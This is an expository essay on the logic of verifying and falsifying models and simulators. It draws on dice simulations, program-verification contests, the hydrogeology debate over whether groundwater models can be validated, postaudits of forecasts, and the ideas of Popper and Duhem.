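# Falsification and verification as ways of assessing models and simulators

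## The two forms of assessment

A model is a representation of a real process from which people derive claims about that process. Examples include a tide table and a set of equations for the spread of an infection. A simulator is a model that runs as a program. It computes forward from a starting state that the user supplies and outputs one possible history of the process. Many simulators draw random numbers, so two runs from the same starting state can give different histories, and users run the program many times to see how the outcomes vary.

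Designers, planners and doctors may act on such outputs, so someone should first find out whether the model is correct. Verification means finding a condition that would guarantee that the model is correct, and trying to establish that it holds. Falsification means finding a condition that would have to hold if the model were correct, and trying to refute it. The two are nearly mirror images in logic, but they require different evidence, and it is easy to mistake a failure at one for a success at the other.

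### What "correct" means

Before assessing a model, we have to decide what "correct" means, and it can mean at least three things. For example, a program might simulate one particular die from a family's board game. The program outputs whole numbers from 1 to 6, each with probability 1/6 and independently of earlier throws.

On the strictest reading, the simulator is correct if its distribution, meaning the list of possible outcomes with the probability of each, exactly matches that of the real die. It does not have to predict the actual throws. Where people act on the process, as doctors act on a patient, the distributions have to match under every sequence of actions. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) call such a simulator "interventionally correct" in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*.

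On a looser reading, the simulator is correct if every face of the real die has a probability within some margin of 1/6, such as one percentage point. On the loosest reading, the simulator only has to be good enough for a stated use. For example, a game designer who wants to know how long a game lasts may accept a simulated average within one turn of the real one.

The verdict on the same die can differ between these readings. Suppose that six comes up with probability 0.17, a third of a percentage point too often, and that the other faces share the difference. The simulator is then wrong on the exact reading, right within the one-point margin, and probably fine for the game designer. In n throws, the share of sixes has a standard error (its typical random variation) of about 0.37/√n, so the family would need roughly 50,000 throws before a gap this small equalled two standard errors.

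Engineers who build simulators mostly have the third reading in mind. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, ties a model's validity to its purpose. The builders choose the output variables that matter for that purpose and set an acceptable range of accuracy for each, before they start on the model or very soon after. A model that has to answer several questions needs a separate check for each, and it may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Setting the range early is a safeguard, because an assessor who sets it after seeing the results can always choose one that the model meets.

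### Two inferences and their lookalikes

Write H for the hypothesis that the assessor goes to work on. In verification, H has this property:

> If H is true, the model is correct.

The assessor tries to show that H is true, and if that works, the model is correct. Logicians call the inference *modus ponens*. In falsification the conditional runs the other way:

> If the model is correct, H is true.

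In falsification, the assessor tries to show that H is false. If they succeed, it follows by *modus tollens* that the model is not correct. Cornish and colleagues compare the two conditionals for digital twins (simulators that predict how a particular real process responds to actions), and take the idea of falsification from the philosopher Karl Popper.

Each inference has an invalid lookalike. The University of Minnesota's *Evaluating Deductive Logic*, a textbook chapter, pairs modus ponens with "affirming the consequent" (if P then Q; Q; therefore P) and modus tollens with "denying the antecedent" (if P then Q; not P; therefore not Q). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts denying the antecedent among the formal fallacies, arguments that anyone can recognise as invalid from their form alone. For an assessor, it is more useful to pair each valid inference with the fallacy that uses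 the same conditional. An assessor who tries to verify and fails risks denying the antecedent, while one who tries to falsify and fails risks affirming the consequent.

The die goes through all four cases, on the exact reading of "correct".

For verification, let H be the hypothesis that the die is a perfectly uniform cube and that the players shake it so hard that its starting position has no influence on how it lands. If H is true, then by symmetry no face is more likely than another, and no throw depends on the last, so the simulator is correct. To establish H, the assessor would need callipers, a good balance and some way of watching the players, and would have little use for a list of past throws.

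Now suppose that the thing in the box turns out not to be a cube. The simulator could still be correct. The die might be a regular twelve-sided one with each number from 1 to 6 on two of its faces, and each number would still have probability 1/6. Being a uniform cube is sufficient for the simulator to be correct, but not necessary, so concluding that the simulator is wrong because the die is not a cube would be denying the antecedent.

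For falsification, the assessor uses the throws. The family records 600 of them, and H is the claim that the record contains between 60 and 140 sixes. If the simulator is correct, the count should be about 100, with a standard deviation of about 9, so H should hold by a wide margin. If the record contains 150 sixes, H is false, and the assessor concludes that the simulator is incorrect.

A perfectly fair die would still fall outside those limits about once in 100,000 such records, so the conditional is not certain and the modus tollens carries a small, known risk of error. Some choices of H carry no such risk. If the programmer had made the common mistake of leaving out the top of the range, the program could never output a six, and a single recorded six would refute it.

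Suppose instead that the record contains 104 sixes. H is then true, but concluding from this that the simulator is correct would be affirming the consequent. A die that lands on three twice as often as on four, but is otherwise fair, is just as likely to produce 104 sixes as a fair die.

| The conditional | What the assessor finds | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the die is a uniform cube, shaken hard, the simulator is correct | It is | Correct | Yes (modus ponens) |
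| The same | It is not: it has twelve faces | Incorrect | No (denying the antecedent) |
| If the simulator is correct, 600 throws contain 60 to 140 sixes | They contain 150 | Incorrect | Yes, bar a small risk (modus tollens) |
| The same | They contain 104 | Correct | No (affirming the consequent) |

Of all the dice that could have been in the box, those that would make the simulator correct form a region. The H of verification marks out a smaller region inside it (the uniform cubes), and the H of falsification marks out a larger region around it (roughly, all the dice with about the right share of sixes). An assessor who can place the real die in the inner region may declare the simulator correct, and one who can place the die outside the outer region may declare the simulator incorrect. Neither argument settles the matter for a die that is inside the outer region but outside the inner one,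 such as the twelve-sided die, for which the simulator is right, or the die with too many threes, for which it is wrong.

Choosing an H that is true exactly when the simulator is correct would remove the ring, but showing that such an H is true is just as hard as the original problem of showing that the simulator is correct. The assessor chooses some other H because the evidence might be able to show whether it is true.

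Another weak point is that the conditionals themselves rest on unstated assumptions. The University of Minnesota chapter gives the example that a car will start if you push the ignition button, which assumes that there is fuel in the tank, the battery is live and the ignition system works. It calls these secondary assumptions, or auxiliary hypotheses. The conditional about the 600 throws also depends on such assumptions. If the person recording the throws wrote down the sixes but skipped some of the other results, the count can fall outside its limits even though the simulator is correct.

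### Three answers, and what makes each trustworthy

Because of the ring, an assessor needs a third answer. An assessor can be treated as a procedure that takes in a model and some evidence and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "no verdict". A pure verifier returns only "correct" or "no verdict", and a pure falsifier returns only "incorrect" or "no verdict". Reading a falsifier's "no verdict" as a pass is again affirming the consequent.

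Two virtues matter in such a procedure, and each has to be defined for one verdict at a time:

- It is *sound for "correct"* if every model to which it gives that verdict is correct.
- It is *sound for "incorrect"* if every model to which it gives that verdict is incorrect.
- It is *complete for "correct"* if every correct model gets that verdict.
- It is *complete for "incorrect"* if every incorrect model gets that verdict.

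Calling a procedure "sound" without naming a verdict means that it is sound for both verdicts, and likewise for "complete". A complete procedure never abstains, since every model is either correct or incorrect.

Completeness for "correct" implies soundness for "incorrect", because if every correct model gets the verdict "correct", no correct model gets the verdict "incorrect". When a procedure has only two possible answers, the reverse also holds, because a correct model that doesn't get "incorrect" must get "correct". The reverse can fail when there is a third answer. For example, the check on 600 throws almost never gives a correct simulator the verdict "incorrect", but it never gives one the verdict "correct" either.

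Naming the verdict each time avoids a confusion in program analysis, where tools search other programs for errors. Lecture slides from the University of Washington define soundness as missing no errors and completeness as raising no false alarms. In the terms above, a tool that misses no errors is sound for "correct", and a tool that raises no false alarms is sound for "incorrect". Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, shows that the two labels swap when someone changes what counts as a violation. A bank's fraud filter that blocks an honest purchase is incomplete if its job is to stop fraud, and unsound if its job is to let customers pay.

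Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A procedure that returns "no verdict" for every model is sound for both verdicts, because it never gives one that could be false, but it is useless. A tool with only two possible answers can be sound for one of them by always giving the other. As Meyer points out, a bank that rejects every transaction lets no fraud through.

When the evidence is random, as throws of a die are, a procedure that gives any verdicts usually can't be perfectly sound, so statisticians accept some rate of error. The statistician Jerzy Neyman briefly described a test with three outcomes in 1976. *Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019) quotes an early statement of this "three-decision problem", in which the options are to accept a hypothesis, reject it or "remain in doubt". Coscrato, Izbicki and Stern (2018) develop the idea in general in *Agnostic tests can control the type I and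 type II errors simultaneously*. If the hypothesis is that the model is correct, one limit, α, caps the probability of rejecting a correct model, and another, β, caps the probability of accepting an incorrect one. Sargent calls these two probabilities the model builder's risk and the model user's risk, and insists on keeping the user's risk small. Remaining undecided counts as a third, milder error, which has the advantage, as *Interpretable hypothesis tests* points out, that one always knows when one has made it.

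Such a test can abstain most of the time when a simulator is close to the boundary between correct and incorrect. Suppose a simulator of a clinic's waiting room counts as correct if real waits are, on average, no longer than simulated ones. The assessor has ten independent differences (real wait minus simulated wait), normally distributed with a known standard deviation of one minute, and allows a 5 per cent chance of each kind of error. Coscrato and colleagues derive the most powerful test for this case. It returns "correct" if the average difference is at or below −0.52 minutes, "incorrect" if it is above +0.52 minutes, and no verdict in between (0.52 is 1.645/√10). If the true average difference is exactly zero, the simulator is only just correct, and the test returns "correct" 5 per cent of the time, returns "incorrect" 5 per cent of the time, and abstains the other 90 per cent.

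More data would narrow the undecided band, but would not change those percentages on the borderline. A simulator just over the line produces practically the same data as one on it. If the test often returned "correct" on the line, it would also do so just beyond it, where that verdict is false, and this would break the limit on the user's risk. The two guarantees therefore make abstentions unavoidable, and a better analysis of the same data would not remove them.

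The guarantees also do not ensure that most accepted models are correct. Coscrato and colleagues describe a test that satisfies both limits while ignoring the data. It uses a random number to accept in 5 per cent of cases, reject in another 5 per cent, and abstain in the rest. If 900 of 1,000 simulators are incorrect, this test will accept about 45 incorrect ones and about 5 correct ones, so nine in ten of its acceptances will be wrong even though it keeps to its stated error rates. An error rate limits how often incorrect models are accepted, but the share of accepted models that are incorrect also depends on how many were incorrect to start with and how often the test accepts correct ones.

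Abstaining must therefore score lower than a right verdict, or nobody would risk giving one, and higher than a wrong verdict. The Competition on Software Verification, a yearly contest between program-analysis tools, scores answers this way. Each tool gets a program and a property, for instance that no integer in the program ever overflows, and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) sets out the scoring scheme. "Unknown" earns no points. A right "true" earns 2 points and a right "false" earns 1, provided that a separate checking tool confirms the result. A wrong "false" loses 16 points and a wrong "true" loses 32. On average, either answer scores better than abstaining only if the tool is right more than about 94 per cent of the time (16/17) when it gives that answer.

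The contest also ranks tools separately for each verdict. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that it already had an overall ranking for finding violations in C programs, and that in 2026 it added a counterpart that counts only points for "true" answers. In SV-COMP's published results, the tool Symbiotic came first for "false" answers but was not in the top three for "true" ones. UAutomizer came first for "true" and third for "false", so being good at one verdict evidently does not make a tool equally good at the other.

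### What engineers mean by the same words

In the simulation literature, "verification" usually means checking a program against its design. *Validation and Verification of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2004) distinguishes the real system, the conceptual model (the equations or logic written down for it) and the computerized model (the program). It defines model verification as "ensuring that the computer program of the computerized model and its implementation are correct". Model validation compares the model with the world to substantiate that, within its intended domain, the model is accurate enough for its intended application. Sargent credits this definition of validation to Schlesinger and colleagues (1979).

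He further divides validation into two kinds. Conceptual model validation checks whether the theories and assumptions behind the design are right and whether the design is reasonable for its purpose. Operational validation checks whether the program's output is accurate enough over the whole intended domain. He places data validity alongside these two kinds. It concerns whether the data for building and testing the model are adequate and correct.

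A program can pass either check and fail the other. If the design specifies six equally likely faces, a program that produces them has correct code but still simulates a loaded die incorrectly. A program that can never output a six has a bug under that design, but it would match a misprinted die that has five equally likely numbers and no six. In this report, "code verification" means the engineers' comparison of program with design, and "verification" alone means the attempt to establish an H that guarantees correctness.

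Both logical forms occur on both sides of the engineers' distinction between checking code and validating a model. Sargent's ways of checking code include correctness proofs, which are verification in the logical sense, and running the program under varied conditions, which mostly serves to falsify. In his account of validation, falsification and verification are asymmetric. A model that is too inaccurate under any one set of conditions in its domain is invalid for that domain, but sufficient accuracy under many sets of conditions does not guarantee that it is valid throughout the domain. If a model fails under some conditions, its builders can still keep it by withdrawing the claim that it applies there.

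The same asymmetry is a reason not to validate a model by scoring, where assessors give marks for different aspects of the validation and pass the model if the totals are high enough. Sargent advises against this practice in the 2004 paper, and the first of his reasons is that a model may get a passing score and still have a defect that needs correcting.

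## Why agreement with observations does not verify a model

A simulated die can match the recorded number of sixes and still be wrong about the threes. People who model the natural world have the same problem with far less data. Hydrogeologists, who study water underground, argued about it in print in the early 1990s, when their models had begun to matter for public policy. Agencies in several countries planned to bury radioactive waste and had to persuade the public that, for millennia, groundwater would not carry it back to the surface (Nordstrom, 2012, *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*). Nobody could wait that long to check, so the agencies relied on simulators and asked their consultants to validate them.

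Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its dictionary sense, to establish that something is true, so their argument is mainly about logical verification, not code verification.

### Closed and open systems

The argument starts from the claim that people can show a proposition to be true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the outcome. Proofs in mathematics are closed in this way, because people fix the meanings of the symbols in advance. Ordinary statements are not. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of an author who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise her paper. It rains, an acquaintance finds that she is out, and he concludes that her statement was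 false. In fact she meant it, but her mother had died. The statement was incomplete, because it made no allowance for such circumstances. (Strictly speaking, the acquaintance has made a hasty refutation, so open systems cause trouble for falsification as well.)

The next premise is that models of nature are always open. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through the ground at every point, but the modeller has measurements from only a few places. Those measurements usually describe a much smaller volume than the model's blocks, which can be metres or kilometres across, and modellers generally don't know the right way to convert from one scale to the other. Drilling more holes helps only up to a point, because closely spaced holes may change how water moves through the rock. Oreskes and colleagues remark that one would have to mine out the whole region to know its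 properties perfectly.

The observations depend on assumptions too. Geochemists often assume that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the water around them, even though many rocks contain evidence of disequilibrium. Such assumptions are auxiliary hypotheses, and the modeller can't be sure in advance that they hold at a new site.

To guarantee that a groundwater model is correct, H would therefore have to state that the equations, every input and every auxiliary hypothesis are right. Oreskes and colleagues accept that someone who had established each of these independently could verify the whole model. But a match between simulated and measured water levels is a consequence of H, so inferring H from the match is affirming the consequent.

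### Two aquifers with the same water levels

Usually many models can match the same observations, which scientists call non-uniqueness and philosophers call underdetermination. A match is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it would be if no other model could produce it.

In a simple example, an aquifer, a body of ground that holds and transmits water, runs from a ridge to a river 2,000 metres away. Rain soaks in evenly and adds R metres of water a year, called recharge. No water crosses beneath the ridge, so all the recharge flows towards the river. The head, h, is the level to which water rises in a well, and x is the well's distance from the ridge. The transmissivity, T, is the flow through each metre of the aquifer's width when the head falls by one metre per metre of distance.

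In a steady state, the flow past any point equals all the recharge that enters between the ridge and that point, which is Rx for each metre of river bank. By Darcy's law, the flow also equals T times the downward slope of the head:

> Rx = −T dh/dx

Integrating from x to the river, at distance L from the ridge, gives the head at every point:

> h = river head + (R/2T)(L² − x²)

R and T enter this formula only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves every head unchanged.

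| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, R | 0.1 m/yr | 0.2 m/yr |
| Transmissivity, T | 10,000 m²/yr | 20,000 m²/yr |
| Head at the ridge, above the river | 20 m | 20 m |
| Head halfway, above the river | 15 m | 15 m |
| Flow into the river, per metre of bank | 200 m³/yr | 400 m³/yr |
| Fall in head at the ridge if a drain there takes 50 m³/yr per metre | 10 m | 5 m |

More wells or more accurate readings would not help to choose between A and B, because both models predict the same reading at every point. Their predictions differ on how much water reaches the river and what a new drain would do, and people build groundwater models to answer questions like these.

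The modeller could tell these models apart by gauging the river, since their flows into it differ by a factor of two. But if recharge varies from place to place, other models would still fit equally well, because for every pattern of recharge with the same total there is a pattern of transmissivity that gives the same heads and the same flow into the river. Oreskes and colleagues say that the available data always underdetermine a model's results, and that people can choose between models that fit equally well only on other grounds, such as simplicity.

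Sometimes two models even share the same equations. *Quelques réflexions sur l'utilisation des modèles en hydrologie* (de Marsily, 1994) describes GR3, a French model with three parameters that converts rainfall into river flow. One parameter was the water level in an imaginary reservoir representing soil moisture. GR3's developer noticed that he could replace it with the percentage of the basin's surface that was saturated without changing the mathematics, so no record of rain and river flow could show which description of the soil was right.

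Non-uniqueness also allows errors to cancel. If model B is correct and a modeller halves both its recharge and its transmissivity, the calculated heads will all still be right. Oreskes and colleagues point out that modellers often cannot know when errors have cancelled.

The US Geological Survey's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time* describes a 1965 model of the Blue River Basin in Nebraska. The model was used to forecast how far water levels would fall by 1982, and the measured declines were somewhat similar in size. But the modellers had greatly underestimated how much water farmers would pump for irrigation. With the true pumping figures, the model would have predicted much larger declines than those measured. The modellers had apparently also underestimated how much water the aquifer released for each metre of decline and how much came from other sources, such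 as streams. These errors offset the error in pumping, and hydrologists found them only because they went back to check the forecast.

### Fitting the model to the data

Models usually match observations because modellers have adjusted them to do so, which is called calibration. In groundwater modelling, for example, the hydraulic heads are usually the best-known part of the system and the properties of the ground are the least known, so modellers adjust the properties until the simulated heads fit the measured ones. This fit is weak evidence that the model is correct, because if the model hadn't fit, they would have kept adjusting it until it did.

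A model with enough adjustable parameters is practically guaranteed to fit the observations. Clifford Voss, the executive editor of *Hydrogeology Journal*, describes a student who gave nearly every measurement point its own region of parameter values. The student was satisfied with the resulting perfect fit, but Voss doubts that the parameter values were the true ones or that the model was useful.

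Modellers often try to test a model by splitting the observational record in two. They calibrate the model on one part, compare its output with the other, and call the second step "verification". Oreskes and colleagues object that the second comparison usually shows a poor match, and that modellers then adjust the parameters again, so the second part of the record also becomes calibration data. They say that the resulting model has only "forced empirical adequacy". The phrase adapts a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that a scientific theory should aim to be empirically adequate because truth is out of reach.

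This objection does not apply to a modeller who leaves the second part of the record alone. Even then, unseen data can only distinguish between models that make different predictions about those data. Suppose the modeller in the aquifer example uses half of the wells to estimate the ratio of R to T and then predicts the heads in the other half. The predictions will be excellent, but they will be the same for models A and B, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

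Oreskes and colleagues give two reasons why a model that fits the past can still fail in the future. Input errors too small to notice over the historical record can grow large over a much longer forecast, and the natural system may change.

### What a match is worth

Oreskes and colleagues still see value in observations. When a model's prediction comes true, the observation *confirms* the model, meaning that it supports the model without proving it. The more numerous and varied the confirming observations are, the more likely it is that the ideas behind the model are sound. Confirmation comes in degrees, and in practice most models agree with only some of the data.

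A small calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose the modeller of the aquifer has three candidates: A, B, and a model C that combines A's recharge with B's transmissivity. Before looking at any data, the modeller gives each a probability of one third. C predicts a head at the ridge only 10 metres above the river. If accurate readings show 20 metres, C drops out, and A and B rise to one half each. The readings have confirmed A, but a thousand more of them would leave it at one half. A single decent measurement of the flow into the river could take it close to 1. (That figure would still assume that one of the three candidates is right.)

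For the same reason, Oreskes and colleagues defend testing a model under conditions unlike those at the site where people will use it. Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, who were planning how to validate models of waste repositories, had argued against tests irrelevant to the regulations, because such tests waste resources and can lead people to reject adequate models. Oreskes and colleagues agree that this sometimes happens, but they think that success in varied settings gives important support to a model's concepts, and that failures help show where the model applies.

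Oreskes and colleagues exempt the mathematics inside a model from their argument, because an algorithm belongs to a closed system and so may be open to proof. They are stricter about the common practice of comparing a program's output with an exact solution, such as the formula for the aquifer above. They would call this comparison "bench-marking". A program that failed to reproduce the 20 metres would be a cause for concern, but we would learn nothing about any real aquifer from one that succeeded. Nor would success show that the program works on harder problems, and people write such programs for problems that have no exact solution.

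### The dispute over the word "valid"

In 1992, hydrogeologists started arguing about whether agreement with observations verifies a model. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (Konikow and Bredehoeft, 1992) treats a model as a scientific hypothesis, which people can test and refute but never prove. It uses case histories from the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico, and the upper Coachella Valley in California to illustrate that calibration has no unique solution.

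The Dakota Aquifer shows how much depends on the conceptual model, which is the modeller's initial picture of the system. The Groundwater Project's *Storage Depletion in a Thick Confining Layer* gives an estimated total discharge of 19.7 cubic kilometres up to 1980, only about 2 per cent of which came from water stored in the aquifer itself. Most of the rest leaked in from the confining layers, neighbouring beds that hold water back. If a modeller had treated those layers as watertight, calibration could have made up for the missing water by exaggerating how much the aquifer stored.

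The French hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied in the same journal that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which no one seriously disputes, and on Darcy's law, which holds well enough in nearly all applications. The aquifer's geometry and parameter values remain uncertain, so modellers should use the model to predict data that were not used to calibrate it. Each success increases confidence in the model but never brings certainty. Andréassian (2023) sets out both sides of the debate in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*.

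Bredehoeft had once reasoned in much the same way. In *Regional flow in the Dakota aquifer* (1983), he, Neuzil and Milly tested their picture of leaking layers by simulating how sulfate would move through the system. The simulation explained the present distribution of sulfate reasonably well, and they reported that this increased their confidence in the picture. Sulfate was also a better test than more measurements of hydraulic head would have been, because it was a different kind of observation.

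In their rejoinder, which Andréassian quotes, Konikow and Bredehoeft complained mainly about terminology. Calling models "valid", they wrote, misleads the public and makes hydrogeologists "look foolish to our scientific colleagues". They agreed that checking old predictions was useful. The next year the USGS adopted their vocabulary. Its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) recommends that USGS modellers report "history matching" or "model evaluation" instead of validation, but concedes that changing the term does not change how much confidence a particular model deserves.

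Both sides gave up on certainty and wanted more testing, so they disagreed less than their language suggests. They differed over how much a passed test shows, and the aquifer example partly supports each side. De Marsily's group was right that a passed test can rule out rival models, as the head readings rule out model C. But models A and B both conserve mass and obey Darcy's law, yet still differ by a factor of two in the flow to the river, and if the unseen data are only more head readings, passing the test does not reduce that difference.

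De Marsily himself set strict limits on what a passed test allows. His 1994 article borrows the three unities of classical tragedy: place, time and action. A fitted model applies only to the site where the modeller fitted it, only while the system stays as it was, and only to the same mechanism. If that mechanism changes, he says, the model "is dead". For something that nobody can observe yet, such as a leak from a waste repository, he describes a different approach, in which scientists map the real geometry and measure each physical process separately. He thought it was too early to judge whether this would succeed. The approach resembles the independent checking of components that Oreskes and colleagues say verification would need.

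Looking back after thirty years, Andréassian notes that neither side had defined "valid" precisely. He says that a model can predict well but explain poorly, and gives the example of Ptolemy's model of the planets, which was right for the wrong reason. He concludes that validation is possible and necessary, provided that people judge the model for its purpose and test it on measurements not used in calibration, possibly ones that require it to extrapolate further.

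In 1986 the hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed a graded series of demanding tests for hydrological models. A modeller might calibrate a model on dry years and use it to predict wet ones, or apply its parameters to a neighbouring river basin. Many years later Klemeš told Andréassian that he had always expected modellers to find excuses to avoid the tests, because those with a model to sell knew that it would not pass.

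The agencies' incentives were no better. Nordstrom asks whether a consultant with a large contract to validate a model would ever report that it can't be validated. He suspects the same consultant could also have invalidated the model if asked to.

### Checking old forecasts

Hydrologists can also compare a forecast made years ago with what happened, which they call a postaudit. A postaudit is harder to pass than a test on held-back data, because the modeller could not have seen the answers and because the pumping or the climate may have changed since the forecast.

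In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) checked a model of two river basins in central Arizona. The hydrologist Anderson had calibrated the model on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to predict water-level changes over the following ten years. Konikow compared the predictions with the changes in 77 wells and found a poor correlation. The predicted declines consistently exceeded the real ones, by an average of 73 feet (22 metres), and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres).

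Konikow found that the forecast had used a badly wrong figure for total pumping. This could explain the average error but not the scatter, because the largest errors in pumping and in water level were in different places. He suggested that the model was also at fault, perhaps because it represented a three-dimensional aquifer in two dimensions or left out the sinking of the land. In the same article he called postaudits a valuable way of "verifying a model", although he later campaigned against such language.

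Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed five postaudits in 1992, and Oreskes and colleagues report that none of the five models had accurately predicted the future. Several of the modellers had calibrated their models on short records that did not cover the natural range of conditions. The USGS describes the same weakness as a common finding of postaudits. A process that hardly matters when people pump little groundwater may become important when they pump more, and a record from years of light pumping contains little information about it.

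Five models are too few to give a failure rate, and whether a forecast was "accurate" depends on how much error one tolerates. A forecast can also fail because people pumped more or less than expected, which is not a fault in how the model represents the ground. Still, the postaudits are good evidence that fitting past observations does not guarantee an accurate forecast, since these models had fit them.

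In some cases the conceptual model itself was wrong. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* examines a model in which leakage from an overlying aquifer supplied 98 to 99 per cent of the water pumped from wells. The postaudit put the true share at 33 per cent. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimates from limited data that new information overturns the conceptual model in 20 to 30 per cent of analyses. Adjusting the parameters of a wrong conceptual model does not correct it, and may hide the mistake by improving the fit.

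### Exact truth and weaker claims

How much verification the argument rules out depends on what "correct" means. If it means exactly true, the case is even stronger than Oreskes and colleagues need. Groundwater moves through different pores at different speeds, and a groundwater model replaces those speeds with an average, so the model is false in its details regardless of the well measurements. But a water manager does not need the speed in each pore, and a looser standard of correctness does not require it.

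Suppose officials will allow the drain along the ridge if the head there falls by no more than 12 metres. Suppose also that records of rain and evaporation show the recharge is between 0.1 and 0.2 metres a year. The heads determine the ratio of recharge to transmissivity, so the transmissivity must be between 10,000 and 20,000 square metres a year, and the head must fall by between 5 and 10 metres. Every model that fits the evidence predicts an acceptable fall, so the officials can approve the drain without knowing which model is correct. If the limit were 8 metres, the same evidence would not be enough to decide, because some of the models that fit it would predict a fall within the limit and others would not. Non-uniqueness therefore prevents the verification of a weaker claim only when the claim is true in some of the models that fit the evidence and false in others.

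Engineers used a model to design a system of wells to contain groundwater. *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system* reports that the wells achieved containment over the required area, even though the model was inaccurate. It had predicted larger changes in water level than the auditors observed, and its estimates of the ground's hydraulic properties were probably wrong by a factor of two to five.

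The officials' conclusion about the drain depends on the assumptions that the ground is uniform, that no water crosses beneath the ridge, and that the flow has reached a steady state. Head readings alone cannot prove these assumptions, and one of them may be false. Oreskes and colleagues would say that the officials have therefore verified nothing, since no general claim about the natural world can be certain. That is right if verification requires certainty, but by that standard nobody could verify that a die is a uniform cube, however good the callipers. Their argument does not rule out verification that rests on stated assumptions or carries a stated risk of error, but it does mean that someone has to defend the assumptions with evidence other than the fit.

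Someone also has to decide what counts as good enough. The Sandia scientists proposed that a model need only be adequate for its purpose, which in their case was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues reply that this assumes the regulations are adequate. A weaker claim is easier to establish, but it protects the public only if it is the claim that matters to them. With the extraction wells, the auditors could check afterwards that the water had stayed where it should. Nobody will be able to check a waste repository in time to change the decision, so the case for it has to rest much more on the assumptions.

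## What failed and passed tests establish

A failed forecast seems to settle more about a model than a successful one does, and in the 1930s Popper gave a logical reason for this. A scientific law is a universal statement, such as "all swans are white". Nobody can derive this law from observations of white swans, however many there are, but anyone who accepts an observation of one black swan can refute it by modus tollens. Popper builds his account of science on this asymmetry in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*.

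The asymmetry that Sargent found in validation has the same source, because a claim that a model is accurate throughout its domain is also universal. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, since failing to see one in a particular place doesn't prove that none exist. Likewise, one crash proves that a program sometimes crashes, but no number of runs without a crash can refute that claim unless they cover every possible input.

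Popper also values laws for what they rule out. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" can't turn out false, so it contains no information about the weather. A forecast that the water table will fall by 0 to 500 metres would pass almost any postaudit but be useless to someone deciding how deep to drill.

A harder objection for Popper is that a theory's defenders can always escape refutation by inventing an ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis, changing a definition, or refusing to accept the observation. Popper admits that logic forbids none of this. He answers with a rule of conduct, that scientists who follow the empirical method do not make these moves. The rule is hard to apply because some rescues are legitimate. A modeller who blames a missed forecast on an unknown leak may be right. This rescue is legitimate if he then looks for the leak in a way that could show there isn't one.

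### Which assumption failed

Almost thirty years earlier, the French physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no prediction in physics follows from a single hypothesis. One of his examples concerns polarised light, which vibrates in a fixed direction. Franz Neumann had assumed that it vibrates parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a polarised beam reflected off glass at 45 degrees should combine with the incoming beam to make alternating light and dark bands. When no bands appeared, Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

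But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates that brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's assumption by taking potential energy as the measure of brightness instead. With M for the model and A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary hypotheses, the conditional is really:

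> If M and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ are all true, the prediction is true.

When a prediction fails, at least one of the hypotheses used to derive it is false, but the failure doesn't show which one. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without dissecting him, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

Konikow faced this problem with the Arizona forecast, which had failed partly because of a wrong figure for pumping. How much a failure counts against a model depends on how sure the assessor is of the auxiliary hypotheses, the other assumptions behind the prediction. Suppose she gives the model an even chance of being right, is 95 per cent sure of the one auxiliary hypothesis she needs, and treats the two as independent. If the prediction fails whenever either is wrong, it has a 52.5 per cent chance of failing, which includes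 a 2.5 per cent chance of failing even though the model is right. A failure therefore lowers the model's chance of being right from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent (2.5/52.5). If she needs ten independent auxiliary hypotheses and is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that they are all right is only about 60 per cent, and the same failure leaves the model with about a 29 per cent chance of being right.

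Duhem used the same point to argue against verifying a hypothesis by elimination, which means listing every hypothesis that could explain the facts and refuting all but one. Newton had held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. According to Duhem, this refuted Newton's system as a whole but not the idea of projectiles, since physicists could have built another system on that idea that agreed with the experiment. Elimination also needs a complete list, and in the aquifer example nobody could show that A, B and C were the only candidates.

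### The extra suspects in a simulator

A simulator adds at least two possible causes of a failed test. The program may contain a mistake, and even a program without mistakes may solve its equations inaccurately. A digital computer cannot follow continuous change exactly, so the programmer replaces it with finite steps. This replacement, called discretisation, is a common source of inaccuracy.

Suppose that a mug of tea at 90°C stands in a room at 20°C, and that it cools at a rate proportional to the difference between the two temperatures. If the constant of proportionality is 0.05 per minute, the exact temperature after t minutes is 20 + 70e^(−0.05t). A simple program works out the rate of cooling at the start of each step and applies it to the whole step. Its answer depends on the length of the step:

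| Length of step | Temperature after 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37.5°C |
| 5 minutes | 42.1°C |
| 2 minutes | 44.4°C |
| 12 seconds | 45.6°C |
| Exact solution | 45.8°C |

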